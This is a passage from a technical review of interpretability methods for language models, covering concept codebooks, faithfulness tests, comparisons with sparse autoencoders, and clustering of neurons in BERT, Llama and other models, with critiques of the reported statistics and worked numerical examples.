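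Yu and colleagues tested a simpler, linear encoder, which reduced the confidence change from 0.493 to 0.487 for RoBERTa on film reviews and from 0.090 to 0.078 for Qwen. They did not test VQLC without an encoder, so it is unclear how much the learned space as a whole contributes.

The learned space also causes a problem in the faithfulness test. VQLC's concept vectors are averages of encoder outputs $z$, but the test removes them from the original representation $h$. The calculation works because the vectors have the same length, but the same coordinate needn't mean the same thing in $z$ and $h$. Yu and colleagues designed the encoder to stay close to the original space, and the large effects suggest that it often does. But k-means and LACOAT take their concept vectors directly from the original space, so the test isn't quite the same for all three methods.

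### A codebook across layers

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses a codebook to predict a higher layer's activations from those of a lower layer. In BERT, for example, it replaces the layer 8 vectors with codes and trains a decoder to produce the layer 12 vectors from those codes. Each layer adds to a running total, so much of the information in layer 8 is still present in layer 12. The aim is to represent such repeated information with a single code.

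The encoder can change each vector only moderately, because at least half of its output is the original vector. During training, the method draws a code at random from the nearest five, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the squared distance. If there were only two codes, at squared distances of 1 and 2, it would choose the nearer one 73% of the time. Sampling gives more codes a chance to be used than always choosing the nearest would.

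The decoder is a six-layer transformer that also has access to the encoder's outputs before they are replaced with codes. These outputs can supply details that the codes lack, so the codes can represent broader concepts. But an accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the codes contain the necessary information.

To test faithfulness, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict each text's label from a lower-layer vector representing the whole text. They then removed the code of the text's most important token from that vector and measured the classifier's accuracy. The test shows what this classifier uses, but removing the code might affect the language model's own predictions differently.

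The cross-layer codebook reduced accuracy more than any other method in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Clustering reduced it most in three, a codebook trained to reconstruct the same layer in two, and sparse autoencoders in two. The cross-layer codebook reduced accuracy more than the same-layer codebook in nine combinations, although in three of these the difference was less than half a percentage point.

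The largest effect was for RoBERTa on film reviews, where accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. With two labels, a classifier that has lost all relevant information should still be right about half the time. An accuracy of 5.9% means the removal usually reversed the evidence, as it did in the numerical example when the score went from 2 to −0.8. The 93% relative drop in accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much of the information about sentiment the code contained.

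The study includes a control that the VQLC paper lacks. It also removed codes that were in use elsewhere in the dataset but did not belong to the text's most important token:

| Model and task | No removal | Random direction | Other codes | Most important token's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 81.9% | 62.0% | 5.9% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.8% | 68.8% | 28.6% | 9.9% |
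| Qwen, film reviews | 87.3% | 87.5% | 70.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen, news topics | 88.8% | 88.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% |

The code for the most important token had a larger effect than other codes in eight of the nine combinations tested, which is good evidence that the choice of code matters. But other codes also had large effects, and for RoBERTa on news topics they caused about 70% of the drop. A comparison with random directions alone would have greatly exaggerated how specific the effect was. Even the comparison with other codes may be too easy, because it favoured codes far from the one under test.

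The codes also separate uses of the same word by sentiment. In one negative film review, "entertainment" belonged to a code with 91% of its tokens from negative reviews. In a positive review, it belonged to a code with 97% of its tokens from positive reviews. Fourteen people guessed the model's predictions for 19 reviews from word clouds alone. They were right 78% of the time with the cross-layer codes and 54% with clustering. The codes thus seem to reveal the predicted sentiment more clearly, but a word cloud can reveal a prediction without explaining why the model made it.

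### Speed and memory

The earlier test of k-means and LACOAT's agglomerative clustering on Qwen vectors of 2,048 numbers also included VQLC:

| | VQLC | K-means | LACOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest completed run | 500,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Time | About 9 minutes for 500,000 | About 7 minutes for 500,000 | About 3.5 hours for 100,000 |
| Peak memory in largest run | 2.5 GB, GPU | 17.5 GB, GPU | 229 GB, CPU |

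LACOAT's memory figures are not directly comparable with the others because they refer to ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than GPU memory.

VQLC uses less memory than k-means because it processes the data in small batches. The 500,000 vectors take about 4.1 GB at 4 bytes per number, so VQLC's 2.5 GB cannot hold them all at once. K-means can also run in mini-batches, but this run apparently kept the full dataset on the GPU. The comparison therefore shows that VQLC scales well, but not that a learned codebook needs less memory than k-means.

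### Faithfulness results for VQLC

Yu and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews, toxic comments and news topics. They removed each concept from the last-layer vector that determines the prediction and reported the average change in confidence. BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned for each task, while the Llama and Qwen models received instructions in a prompt. Each cell gives the results for VQLC, k-means and LACOAT, in that order:

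| Model | Film reviews | Toxic comments | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.495 / 0.508 / 0.502 | 0.479 / 0.482 / 0.480 | 0.749 / 0.504 / 0.748 |
| RoBERTa | 0.493 / 0.499 / 0.484 | 0.466 / 0.483 / 0.481 | 0.726 / 0.718 / 0.722 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 0.060 / 0.023 / 0.041 | 0.123 / 0.050 / 0.080 | 0.028 / 0.010 / 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.090 / 0.063 / 0.063 | 0.168 / 0.157 / 0.167 | 0.195 / 0.203 / 0.196 |

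VQLC had the largest change in seven of the twelve combinations, including six of the nine in the paper's main table, which leaves out BERT. Some of these wins are too small to mean much, such as 0.028 against 0.026 for Llama on news topics. For Qwen on toxic comments, VQLC's lead over LACOAT is 0.001, but its results varied by about 0.016 between runs. Its clear wins are for Llama on film reviews and toxic comments and for Qwen on film reviews.

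The results for BERT and RoBERTa may be weak evidence of which concepts are better. If removing a concept leaves a classifier with almost no information, its confidence should fall from nearly 1 to about 0.5 with two labels (film reviews and toxic comments) or 0.25 with four (news topics). These are drops of about 0.5 and 0.75, and all but one of the results for these models are close to them. So the test may be removing most of the useful information whichever method supplies the concept.

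The exception is k-means for BERT on news topics, at 0.504. This one result accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the overall averages for VQLC (0.339) and k-means (0.308). LACOAT averages 0.333, almost the same as VQLC. K-means may also have been at a disadvantage because the study assigned new tokens to its centres by cosine similarity, while standard k-means forms clusters by Euclidean distance. For example, a token at (2, 1) is much closer to a centre at (1, 0) than to one at (10, 10), but cosine similarity would assign it to the centre at (10, 10).

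VQLC's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. For RoBERTa on news topics, increasing the codebook from 400 to 800 codes lowered the confidence change by 0.017, compared with VQLC's lead of 0.008 over k-means.

### Ratings from language models

Yu and colleagues also had three language models rank the explanations for 50 texts in each of the 12 combinations. The models received the text, the prediction and a sample of words or sentences from each concept. VQLC had the best average rank in eight combinations, LACOAT in three and k-means in one.

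These rankings often disagree with the faithfulness results. For Llama, VQLC produced the largest confidence change on all three tasks but ranked best on none. For BERT, it ranked best on all three, although k-means produced a larger confidence change on two. The judges saw only texts and concepts, so they could assess how plausible an explanation was but not whether the model relied on it.

K-means won only for Llama on news topics, but by a wide margin, with an average rank of 1.19 (1 is best) compared with 1.91 for LACOAT and 2.08 for VQLC. The judges also agreed least here, at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 elsewhere, and k-means had its smallest confidence change, 0.010. The win is therefore weak evidence for k-means, but it also shows that the rankings and the confidence changes have little to do with each other.

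Several of VQLC's wins were narrow. For Qwen on news topics, the average ranks were 2.00, 2.05 and 2.07, and each varied by about 0.06 between runs. The judge's prompt had a field for each method's name, and the paper doesn't say whether the names were disguised. If they weren't, labels showing that one explanation came from k-means and another from a newer method might have influenced the rankings.

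### Comparison with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a sum of several features, while VQLC assigns it a single code. To compare them, Yu and colleagues grouped tokens by their most active feature, averaged the original representations in each group, and removed the average by projection. On three tasks with a newer Qwen model, VQLC had a larger effect than these groups. The paper's appendix adds groups of tokens that share the same five most active features. It also tests setting the most active features to zero directly and rebuilding the representation from the rest. These are the confidence changes:

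| Model and task | VQLC | Groups by top feature | Groups by top five | Top feature set to zero | Top five set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news topics | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.167 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Gemma, news topics | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
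| Gemma, film reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

Explaining a whole prediction with only the top feature is an unfair test of sparse autoencoders, which are designed to divide information among several features. The most active feature may have little to do with the task. Grouping tokens by that feature also turns the autoencoder into a clustering method, which discards its main advantage. With all variants included, VQLC has the largest effect in only three of the six rows.

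Grouping by the top five features produced 176,251 groups for Qwen on news topics, while VQLC used only 399 codes, so many of the groups probably contain only a few tokens. Setting features to zero is closer to how researchers normally use sparse autoencoders. But an autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, and the errors can affect the output even if no feature is removed. Yu and colleagues don't describe a correction for these errors, which may account for some of the effect.

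The methods also remove different amounts of information. VQLC's concept vector may account for most of a representation, while a single autoencoder feature may account for very little. A fairer test would remove equally large parts with each method. VQLC also learned its codes from the task's training data, whereas the autoencoders had already been trained for general use.

The cross-layer study removed the directions to which the ten most active features respond. For BERT on film reviews, this left an accuracy of 46.6%, lower than the 53.1% for the cross-layer codebook. Removing only the top feature left 68.8%, which would have reversed the order of the two methods.

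For Llama and Qwen, removing ten features had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that the autoencoders split concepts among too many features. Another possible reason is that the test represented each text by the average of all its token vectors. The features of one token may contribute little to that average, whereas a code vector may also include what most tokens have in common. Testing the features on the vector the model uses for its prediction would help distinguish between the two explanations.

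## Grouping neurons that behave alike

Several neurons can carry much the same information or contribute to the same behaviour, so studying them one at a time can miss what they do together. Testing every possible group is impractical, because the 768 output coordinates of a single BERT layer form about 295,000 pairs and 75 million triples. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues mention a shortcut in which researchers cluster neurons with similar activations, then alter the values of a whole cluster and see how the model's output changes. They caution that all such shortcuts are approximations and can miss important groups.

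### Correlation clustering with four neurons

Correlation clustering works on the columns of the activation matrix. It computes Pearson's correlation $r$ for every pair of neurons over a corpus, sets the distance between them to $1-|r|$, and builds a tree with average linkage. The researcher then cuts the tree at a chosen distance.

Suppose four neurons have these correlations:

| Pair | Correlation | Distance |
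|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 and any other | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Neurons 1 and 2 merge at 0.1. Neuron 3 joins them at (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25, and neuron 4 joins last, at 0.9. Cutting the tree at 0.3 gives {1, 2, 3} and {4}.

Neuron 3 is in the first cluster even though it tends to be low when the other two are high. This grouping is reasonable for choosing inputs to a linear classifier, which can give neuron 3 a negative weight. But it is a problem when labeling clusters by their most strongly activating tokens, because neuron 3 will have different top tokens from neurons 1 and 2. With a distance of $1-r$, neuron 3 would be 1.75 from the pair, farther than neuron 4 is.

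With average linkage, the threshold limits only the mean distance between the two groups joined at each merge, so a cluster can contain neurons that are farther apart than the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues, in their 2020 redundancy study, instead describe it as the maximum distance between any two neurons in a cluster. If we cut the example tree at 0.27, neurons 2 and 3 share a cluster, although they are 0.3 apart. Complete linkage would enforce the stated maximum, since it would add neuron 3 only at 0.3.

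A few extreme tokens can create a high correlation between unrelated neurons. Suppose two neurons each take the value 1 or −1 on 999 tokens, with no correlation between them, and both reach 100 on the first token of the text. That one token raises their correlation from 0 to about 0.91. In models with massive activations, researchers should drop the affected tokens before computing correlations.

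Correlation clustering of neurons is ordinary agglomerative clustering with a distance based on correlation. Dalvi and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Bansal, Blum and Chawla that used the name "correlation clustering" for a different problem, on graphs. In that problem, each pair of items is marked "similar" or "different", and the goal is to find the grouping that contradicts the fewest marks.

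### One neuron per cluster in BERT and XLNet

Dalvi and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base and XLNet-base, a model of similar size with a different training objective. Each has 9,984 output coordinates. They used about 44,000 tokens from the Penn Treebank and kept only the last piece of words that were split into pieces. They also tried k-means and DBSCAN, which finds dense regions, and saw no noticeable difference in the clusters.

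To find out how much information the clusters share, they kept one randomly chosen neuron from each cluster and discarded the rest. They then trained simple classifiers on the remaining neurons for eleven tasks. Four tasks involve labelling words, for example with parts of speech, and seven involve judging sentences or pairs of sentences. For the sentence tasks, they first fine-tuned the model and used the vector of its opening marker. The number of clusters differs between tasks, apparently because they clustered each task's activations separately. These are BERT's averages over all eleven tasks:

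| Threshold | Neurons kept | Share removed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 9,984 | 0% | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 4,935 | 51% | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 72% | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 1,488 | 85% | 88.2% |
| 0.8 | 1,050 | 89% | 86.7% |
| 0.9 | 659 | 93% | 72.5% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the classifiers thus did about as well with 85% of BERT's neurons removed. XLNet is about equally redundant by this test, since 85% of its neurons can also be removed when the results are averaged over all eleven tasks. Dalvi and colleagues report 92% for XLNet at the same threshold and conclude that it is more redundant than BERT, but their XLNet figure averages the neuron counts of only the four word-labelling tasks. On those tasks, 92% of BERT's neurons can be removed too, leaving about 792, compared with 830 for XLNet.

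The effect varied between tasks, which the average does not show. At a threshold of 0.9, BERT's part-of-speech accuracy was still 95.6% with 443 neurons, while its sentence-similarity score fell from 89.5% to 32.5%. Some scores are also noisy. The test set for one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, has only 277 examples, and the score rose from 66.8% to 69.0% when raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 removed about 850 more neurons.

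At a threshold of 0.3, the neurons removed as redundant are roughly copies of the ones that remain. They may not be at 0.7, where two groups can merge with an average $|r|$ of only 0.3, and a neuron with that correlation predicts 9% of another's variance. The classifiers may do well because they can combine many weakly related neurons, or because classification doesn't require most of the information in the full set.

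Comparing the result with random subsets of the same size would help to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't describe such a comparison. Its results for single layers are the next best thing, since using one layer removes 92% of the neurons without any clustering:

| Word-labelling task | All neurons | One per cluster (about 790) | BERT's layer 7 (768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
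| Semantic tags | 92.0% | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| Categorial grammar | 89.8% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Phrase boundaries | 94.5% | 94.1% | 95.1% |

The last layer alone matched or beat the 1,404 to 2,315 cluster representatives on six of the seven sentence tasks. Keeping one suitable layer is therefore generally at least as good as keeping one neuron per cluster. The study gives strong evidence that BERT's layers repeat much of the information these tasks need, but weaker evidence that correlation clustering is a particularly good way to find that repetition.

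### What removing a neuron meant

Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons only from a classifier's input, after running BERT with all of them. The result doesn't mean that BERT would still work without 85% of its neurons. A neuron they discarded from layer 4 may be essential for computing the ones they kept from layer 9.

In the same study, Dalvi and colleagues tried to speed up the whole process. They first looked for the lowest layer that was good enough for a task and didn't run the layers above it. They then used correlation clustering to reduce the number of neurons, and a supervised method to rank the remaining ones by their usefulness for the task. For parts of speech, they needed only the embedding layer and two others, which reduced the parameters in use from 110 million to 37 million. The final classifier used 300 neurons and scored 93.9%, compared with 95.2% for the full set.

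Across the word-labelling tasks, skipping layers made BERT 2.8 times as fast on average. The sentence tasks needed nearly all the layers, so skipping layers made BERT only 1.1 times as fast. Reducing the number of neurons sped up the classifier, from 50 seconds to 10 in one test, but did not speed up BERT itself.

Dalvi and colleagues also found that, at a threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters lay within one layer or in neighbouring layers. They don't say whether this figure includes single-neuron clusters, which lie within one layer by definition and would inflate it.

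Much of the similarity between neighbouring layers could come from the running total that passes from layer to layer, because a coordinate's value in layer 5 is largely carried over from layer 4. Suppose a coordinate has a variance of 1 and each layer adds an unrelated update with a variance of 0.25. If we ignore the rescaling after each step, the coordinate's correlation with its starting value is $1/\sqrt{1.25}=0.89$ after one layer and $1/\sqrt{2.25}=0.67$ after five. The distances (one minus the correlation) are 0.11 and 0.33, so a threshold of 0.3 would tend to group the same coordinate across nearby layers but not distant ones.

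If this explains many of the clusters, it weakens Dalvi and colleagues' case for making layers narrower instead of reducing their number. They recommend this because similar neurons are so close together, but a coordinate that carries information from layer 4 to layer 6 must also exist in layer 5, even if it seems redundant for classification. Counting how many clusters contain the same coordinate from several layers would test this explanation.

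### Grouping hidden units by weights or by co-activation

Each layer computes the hidden units of its feed-forward block afresh, so they don't have this running total. Researchers have grouped these units in two main ways.

One way to group neurons is to cluster their input weight vectors $k_i$ with k-means. Neurons with similar vectors should respond to similar tokens, and this method requires no text. The other way is to run text through the model and build a graph that connects neurons that are often active on the same tokens. An algorithm then divides the graph into groups with many connections inside them and few between them.

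Clustering neurons by their weights can produce different groups from clustering them by their activations. For example, two ReLU units with input vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have weights at right angles, so clustering by weights would tend to separate them. But if the layer's inputs are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1), both units have activations of 1, 2 and 0, and their correlation is exactly 1. This could easily happen in real models, since token representations tend to lie in a narrow cone. Co-activation depends on what the text contains as well as on the weights, which determine what a unit could respond to.

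Counting shared tokens overstates the similarity of units that are often active, because they overlap by chance. With 1,000 tokens, two unrelated units that are each active on half of them share about 250. Two units that are active on only the same 10 tokens share just 10, although they always occur together. Correlation is a better measure here, since it is about 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. But it is unreliable for units that are rarely active. If two units each respond to only two tokens in the corpus and have one in common, their correlation is about 0.5, based on a single shared token.

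Zhang, Lin and colleagues used both approaches in *MoEfication* (2021). They divided each feed-forward layer into equal groups of units, called experts, and trained a small network to choose which experts to compute for each input. The models kept over 95% of their performance while using 10% to 30% of the feed-forward parameters at a time. Unlike the redundancy study, *MoEfication* removed units from the running model, but only for the current input.

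A group that the model can skip may still have no recognisable function. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), by some of the same researchers, looked for functions directly and found that neurons specialised in the same function tend to gather in certain experts, and that disturbing those experts affects that function. In 2026, the study of decoupled function modules described earlier grouped neurons and text samples at the same time, and Shilov and colleagues searched for communities among hidden units from six layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

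### Rare-token neurons

Some researchers start with neurons that have a known effect and ask whether those neurons form a group. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) did this for neurons that affect predictions of rare words, using the last feed-forward layer of Pythia and GPT-2 models. They fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the loss on rare words changed. In Pythia-410M, the most influential 1.7% of neurons stood out from the rest, and 87.4% had very little effect.

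They then compared 50 neurons that make rare words more likely, 50 that make them less likely, and a random control group. These are the average correlations between neurons in the same group:

| Model | Boosting | Suppressing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
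| GPT-2 XL | 0.036 | 0.016 | −0.007 |

The average correlations between neurons are too small to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that rare-token neurons form a coordinated subnetwork. Even the highest average, 0.052, means that one neuron typically predicts only about 0.3% of another's variance, and in GPT-2 Large both groups of rare-token neurons have lower averages than the random group. Strong positive and negative correlations could cancel out in these averages, but the study doesn't report average absolute values, which would show whether they do.

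The study's main text gives a much higher figure, an average cosine similarity of 0.41 within the groups compared with 0.03 for random neurons. Cosine similarity can be high without any correlation, because it doesn't subtract each neuron's mean. For example, the activations (3, 1, 3, 1) and (3, 3, 1, 1) have a correlation of 0 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. The rare-token neurons may have larger average activations than random ones, without rising and falling together.

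Liu and colleagues also clustered the neurons, using a distance of $1-|r|$ with Ward's rule and a threshold of 0.5. They planned to count the clusters as a measure of how modular the group is, but they give no count. Ward's rule is a poor match for this distance. It minimises the scatter around cluster means, so it needs distances that actual points could have. For standardised activations $x$ and $y$ over $T$ tokens,

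$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=2T(1-r)$$

so Ward's rule is suitable if the squared distances are proportional to $1-r$. Taking the absolute value of $r$ breaks this connection.

Suppose neuron 2 has a correlation of 0.71 with neurons 1 and 3, which are uncorrelated with each other. If distance is one minus the correlation, neuron 2 is 0.29 from each of the others, while neurons 1 and 3 are 1 apart. No three points can be arranged like this, because the path from neuron 1 to neuron 3 through neuron 2 would be shorter than the direct path.

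Programs that treat their input as squared distances would take the square roots, 0.54, 0.54 and 1, and three points can be placed at those distances. But a fourth neuron can make the arrangement impossible again. If it has a correlation of −0.71 with neuron 1, 0.71 with neuron 3 and 0 with neuron 2, then neurons 2 and 4 must be 1 apart. But both must also lie 0.21 from the midpoint between neurons 1 and 3, so they can be at most 0.42 apart.

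A program will still draw a tree from such distances, but the heights no longer measure added scatter, so a threshold of 0.5 has no clear meaning. Average linkage avoids this problem because it doesn't use cluster means. If the sign of a correlation matters, another solution is to apply Ward's rule directly to the standardised activations.

### Correlated neurons and their effects

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, found that neurons that respond to the same semantic role, such as who performs an action or when it happens, had an average correlation of about 0.24, compared with 0.10 for neurons that respond to different roles. Part of this difference comes from how they selected the neurons. They looked for directions of variation in the activations that distinguish the roles, then took the five neurons that contribute most to each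 direction. Neurons that contribute strongly to the same direction tend to vary together.

They tested the groups by setting the neurons' weights to zero, fine-tuning the model to answer questions about roles, and measuring performance on each role. In their two smallest models, removing the neurons for the performer of an action lowered the score for that role by 1.9 to 2.9 points. In the largest model, which has 57 million parameters outside the embeddings, removing them raised the score by 14.4 points.

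These figures come from single runs, so their exact size means little, but the change from harmful to harmless or helpful also appeared in repeated runs with GPT-2 and Pythia. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models spread the information more widely and that the selected neurons interfere with it. Fine-tuning after the removal may also have helped each model compensate. Either way, a group of neurons can respond to the same role without being necessary for it.

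### K-means on concept scores

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, grouped neurons by their response to a single concept. To get one vector for the concept, they averaged GPT-2 Large's last-layer vectors over all the tokens in 2,000 example texts. They then fed this vector into the model as if it were a word's input embedding, recorded each hidden unit's activation, and used k-means to group the units by that single value.

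When each neuron is represented by a single number, k-means only divides a line into intervals. Neurons with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 might form one group, and those with activations of 1.9 and 2.0 another. Two neurons in the same group can behave quite differently on real text. The concept vector is also an unusual input, because it comes from the last layer and the model never received anything like it in training. The groups are therefore much weaker evidence of shared behaviour than correlations over thousands of tokens would be.

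Kavuri and colleagues ranked the groups by their average effect on words related to the concept and switched off the top one. They tested this on short biographies, where the model had to give a higher probability to male or female words. For comparison, they also switched off individual neurons with the largest effect on male words relative to female ones:

| Neurons switched off | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
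|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| Best single "male" neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| Best 11 "male" neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| "Cluster of 10" | 63.7% | 40.8% |
| "Cluster of 33" | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| "Cluster of 100" | 16.8% | 9.7% |

Switching off the individual neurons lowered accuracy for men and slightly raised it for women, while switching off the clusters lowered it for both. Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the clusters contain neurons the model needs to connect people with the right pronouns, not just neurons for gender bias. The ranking may also partly explain the results, because they chose the clusters by total effect and the individual neurons by the difference between male and female words.

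The cluster results are hard to interpret for two other reasons. First, it is unclear whether the reported numbers count clusters or the neurons in a cluster. The method section varies the number of clusters, K, but the analysis refers to "33 neurons". Counting neurons fits the results better, because a higher K should usually make the top cluster smaller and its removal less harmful. Second, the scoring rule always chooses one of the two genders, so a model that had lost all information about gender should be right about half the time on average. With the "cluster of 100", the average was 13%. Either the model systematically chose the wrong gender or the scoring didn't work as described.

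### Clustering languages within each neuron

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) clusters languages separately for each hidden unit, based on how the unit responds to them. Units whose responses distinguish the same language or languages then form a group.

The study ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, with 100,000 tokens per language. For each unit, it recorded the distribution of activations in each language and measured how much each pair of distributions overlaps:

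$$S(k,k')=\int \min\big(p_k(v),\,p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ in language $k$. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. If a unit's activations are spread evenly between −2 and −1 in English and between −1.5 and −0.5 in French, the overlap is 0.5. Earlier methods counted how often an activation is positive, so they would not distinguish these two languages.

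Single linkage then divides the seven languages into two groups, choosing the division that minimizes the maximum overlap between languages in different groups. Suppose a unit has an overlap of 0.7 for Chinese and Japanese, 0.9 for French and Spanish, and at most 0.3 for all other pairs. The best division is {Chinese, Japanese} and {French, Spanish}, with a maximum overlap of 0.3. The study keeps a unit only if this maximum is below a strict limit, and links it to the smaller group of languages.

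Single linkage is a sensible choice because the method only has to find a clear gap between two sets of languages. It tends to form chains, which is a drawback when the aim is to find compact clusters, but here the languages within a set don't all have to be alike.

To test the units, the study replaced their activations with the average from the other languages and measured how much the model's loss increased. It did the same with units from LAPE, an earlier method based on how often a unit's activation is positive. On Wikipedia text, replacing the new method's 2,972 single-language units in Llama raised the loss in their own language 4.9 times as much per unit as replacing LAPE's 4,587. On a reading test, accuracy in the target language fell by 4.9 percentage points, about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing, while accuracy in other languages hardly changed.

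The selected units' activations differ greatly between languages, so replacing them with averages from other languages changes them a lot, and any change that large might raise the loss. To test this, the study changed random units in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by only 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected units, and affected all languages equally. The size of the change alone therefore does not explain the effect of replacing the selected units.

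The earlier methods would have missed many of the units for English, since 63% to 72% of those units have a negative average activation on English text. Adjusting the negative units switched the output from English to another language in 75% of cases, compared with 15% for the positive units. The positive units worked better for switching into English, at 96% compared with 71%.

Of the units linked to Chinese, 93% were also linked to at least one other language, most often Japanese. Changing the 232 units for Chinese and Japanese raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. The study attributes this overlap to the characters the two languages share. Testing Japanese text written only in its phonetic scripts would show whether the characters are the reason. The groups also depend on the languages studied, so adding more could turn some single-language units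 into shared ones.

In both models, the feed-forward block multiplies a gate value by a second value, so researchers have to choose whether to treat the gate or the product as the unit's activation. The gate is positive about 25% of the time overall, but about three times as often in the most active language as in the least active one. The product is positive about 50% of the time in every language. Methods that count positive values therefore lost 74% to 90% of their ability to find language-specific units when they used the product, while the overlap method lost 29% to 37%. The choice also matters for co-activation graphs, because it changes when a unit counts as active.

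### Memory costs and what one layer misses

A correlation matrix for BERT's 9,984 output coordinates takes 0.4 GB at 4 bytes per number. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. A correlation matrix for all of them has about 210 billion entries and takes 842 GB. Storing each pair once would halve this, as would using 2 bytes per number.

A matrix for a single layer takes only 0.8 GB, so clustering each layer separately is easy. All 32 matrices together take 26 GB, but a program can process them one at a time. The overlap method for languages also needs little memory, because it never compares units with each other. Its seven histograms of 400 values for every unit in the model take about 5 GB.

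Separate matrices for each layer cover only 1 in 32 of the possible pairs. They can't show that a unit in layer 10 always responds to the same tokens as one in layer 11, or that a group begins in an early layer and continues in a late one. The redundancy study's finding about neighbouring layers doesn't justify ignoring such pairs, because it concerns output coordinates and the 95% it reports includes clusters that span more than one layer.

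Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for small sets of neurons that, when changed, make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt, such as translating a word from English to French. Their neurons are coordinates of attention head outputs, not hidden units. Across 12 tasks and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, changing between 1 and 64 neurons was usually enough. When they could change only a few neurons, sets spread over several layers clearly worked better than sets from a single layer.

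These neurons work together, but they needn't be similar. Ernst and colleagues found that the best change to one neuron can depend on the change to another in a different layer, so they adjusted the whole set repeatedly instead of choosing each neuron separately. Two neurons could have this joint effect even if their activations are uncorrelated. A full correlation matrix could therefore miss such groups, although it would reveal groups across layers that separate matrices would not.

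One way to compare layers without the full matrix is to add one matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, which brings the total to 63 matrices, or 52 GB. This would detect links between neighbouring layers but not distant ones. Another option is to cluster each layer first and then compare the clusters. With 1,000 clusters per layer, the second step compares 32,000 clusters and needs a 4 GB matrix.

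The second option requires a single activation vector for each cluster. The usual choice, the average of its members, can fail when the distance is $1-|r|$. Two neurons with a correlation of −1 and equal variance have a distance of 0, but their average is constant and carries no information. Reversing the sign of one neuron before averaging solves this for a pair. In larger clusters with weaker correlations, there may be no choice of signs that makes every pairwise correlation positive, so using one actual neuron to represent each cluster is safer.

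## Clustering when one neuron has several meanings

The methods for grouping neurons put each neuron in a single group. If a neuron responds to several unrelated patterns, its group can misdescribe it. In this invented example, n1 responds to river words, n3 to months, and n2 to both:

| Tokens | n1 | n2 | n3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 river words | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 months | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 other words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

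Neuron n2 has a correlation of 0.78 with n1 and 0.33 with n3. Correlation clustering with a distance limit of 0.5 therefore groups n1 with n2 and puts n3 in its own cluster. The obvious label for the pair, "river words", omits months, which account for 40% of n2's total activation.

The same neuron can also join a different cluster when the text changes. In a 20-token text with two river words and eight month names, n2's correlation is 0.56 with n1 and 0.65 with n3, so it joins n3 instead.

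When one neuron has several meanings, researchers have either kept the neuron and clustered the examples that activate it, or replaced neurons with sparse autoencoder features and clustered those.

### Neuron embeddings

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, clusters the texts that strongly activate one neuron. Each text needs a vector that reflects why the neuron responded to it. Foote takes the vector $h$ that enters the feed-forward block at the most strongly activating token and multiplies it, coordinate by coordinate, by the neuron's input weights $w$:

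$$e=h\odot w,\qquad e_j=h_j w_j$$

Each entry of the neuron embedding $e$ is one coordinate's contribution to the sum $h\cdot w$, which determines the neuron's activation.

Suppose a neuron has the weights (1, 1, 0), and the third coordinate reflects the type of document:

| Token | $h$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| *shore* in a travel article | (4, 0, 6) | (4, 0, 0) |
| *May* in a travel article | (0, 4, 6) | (0, 4, 0) |
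| *shore* in a court report | (4, 0, −6) | (4, 0, 0) |

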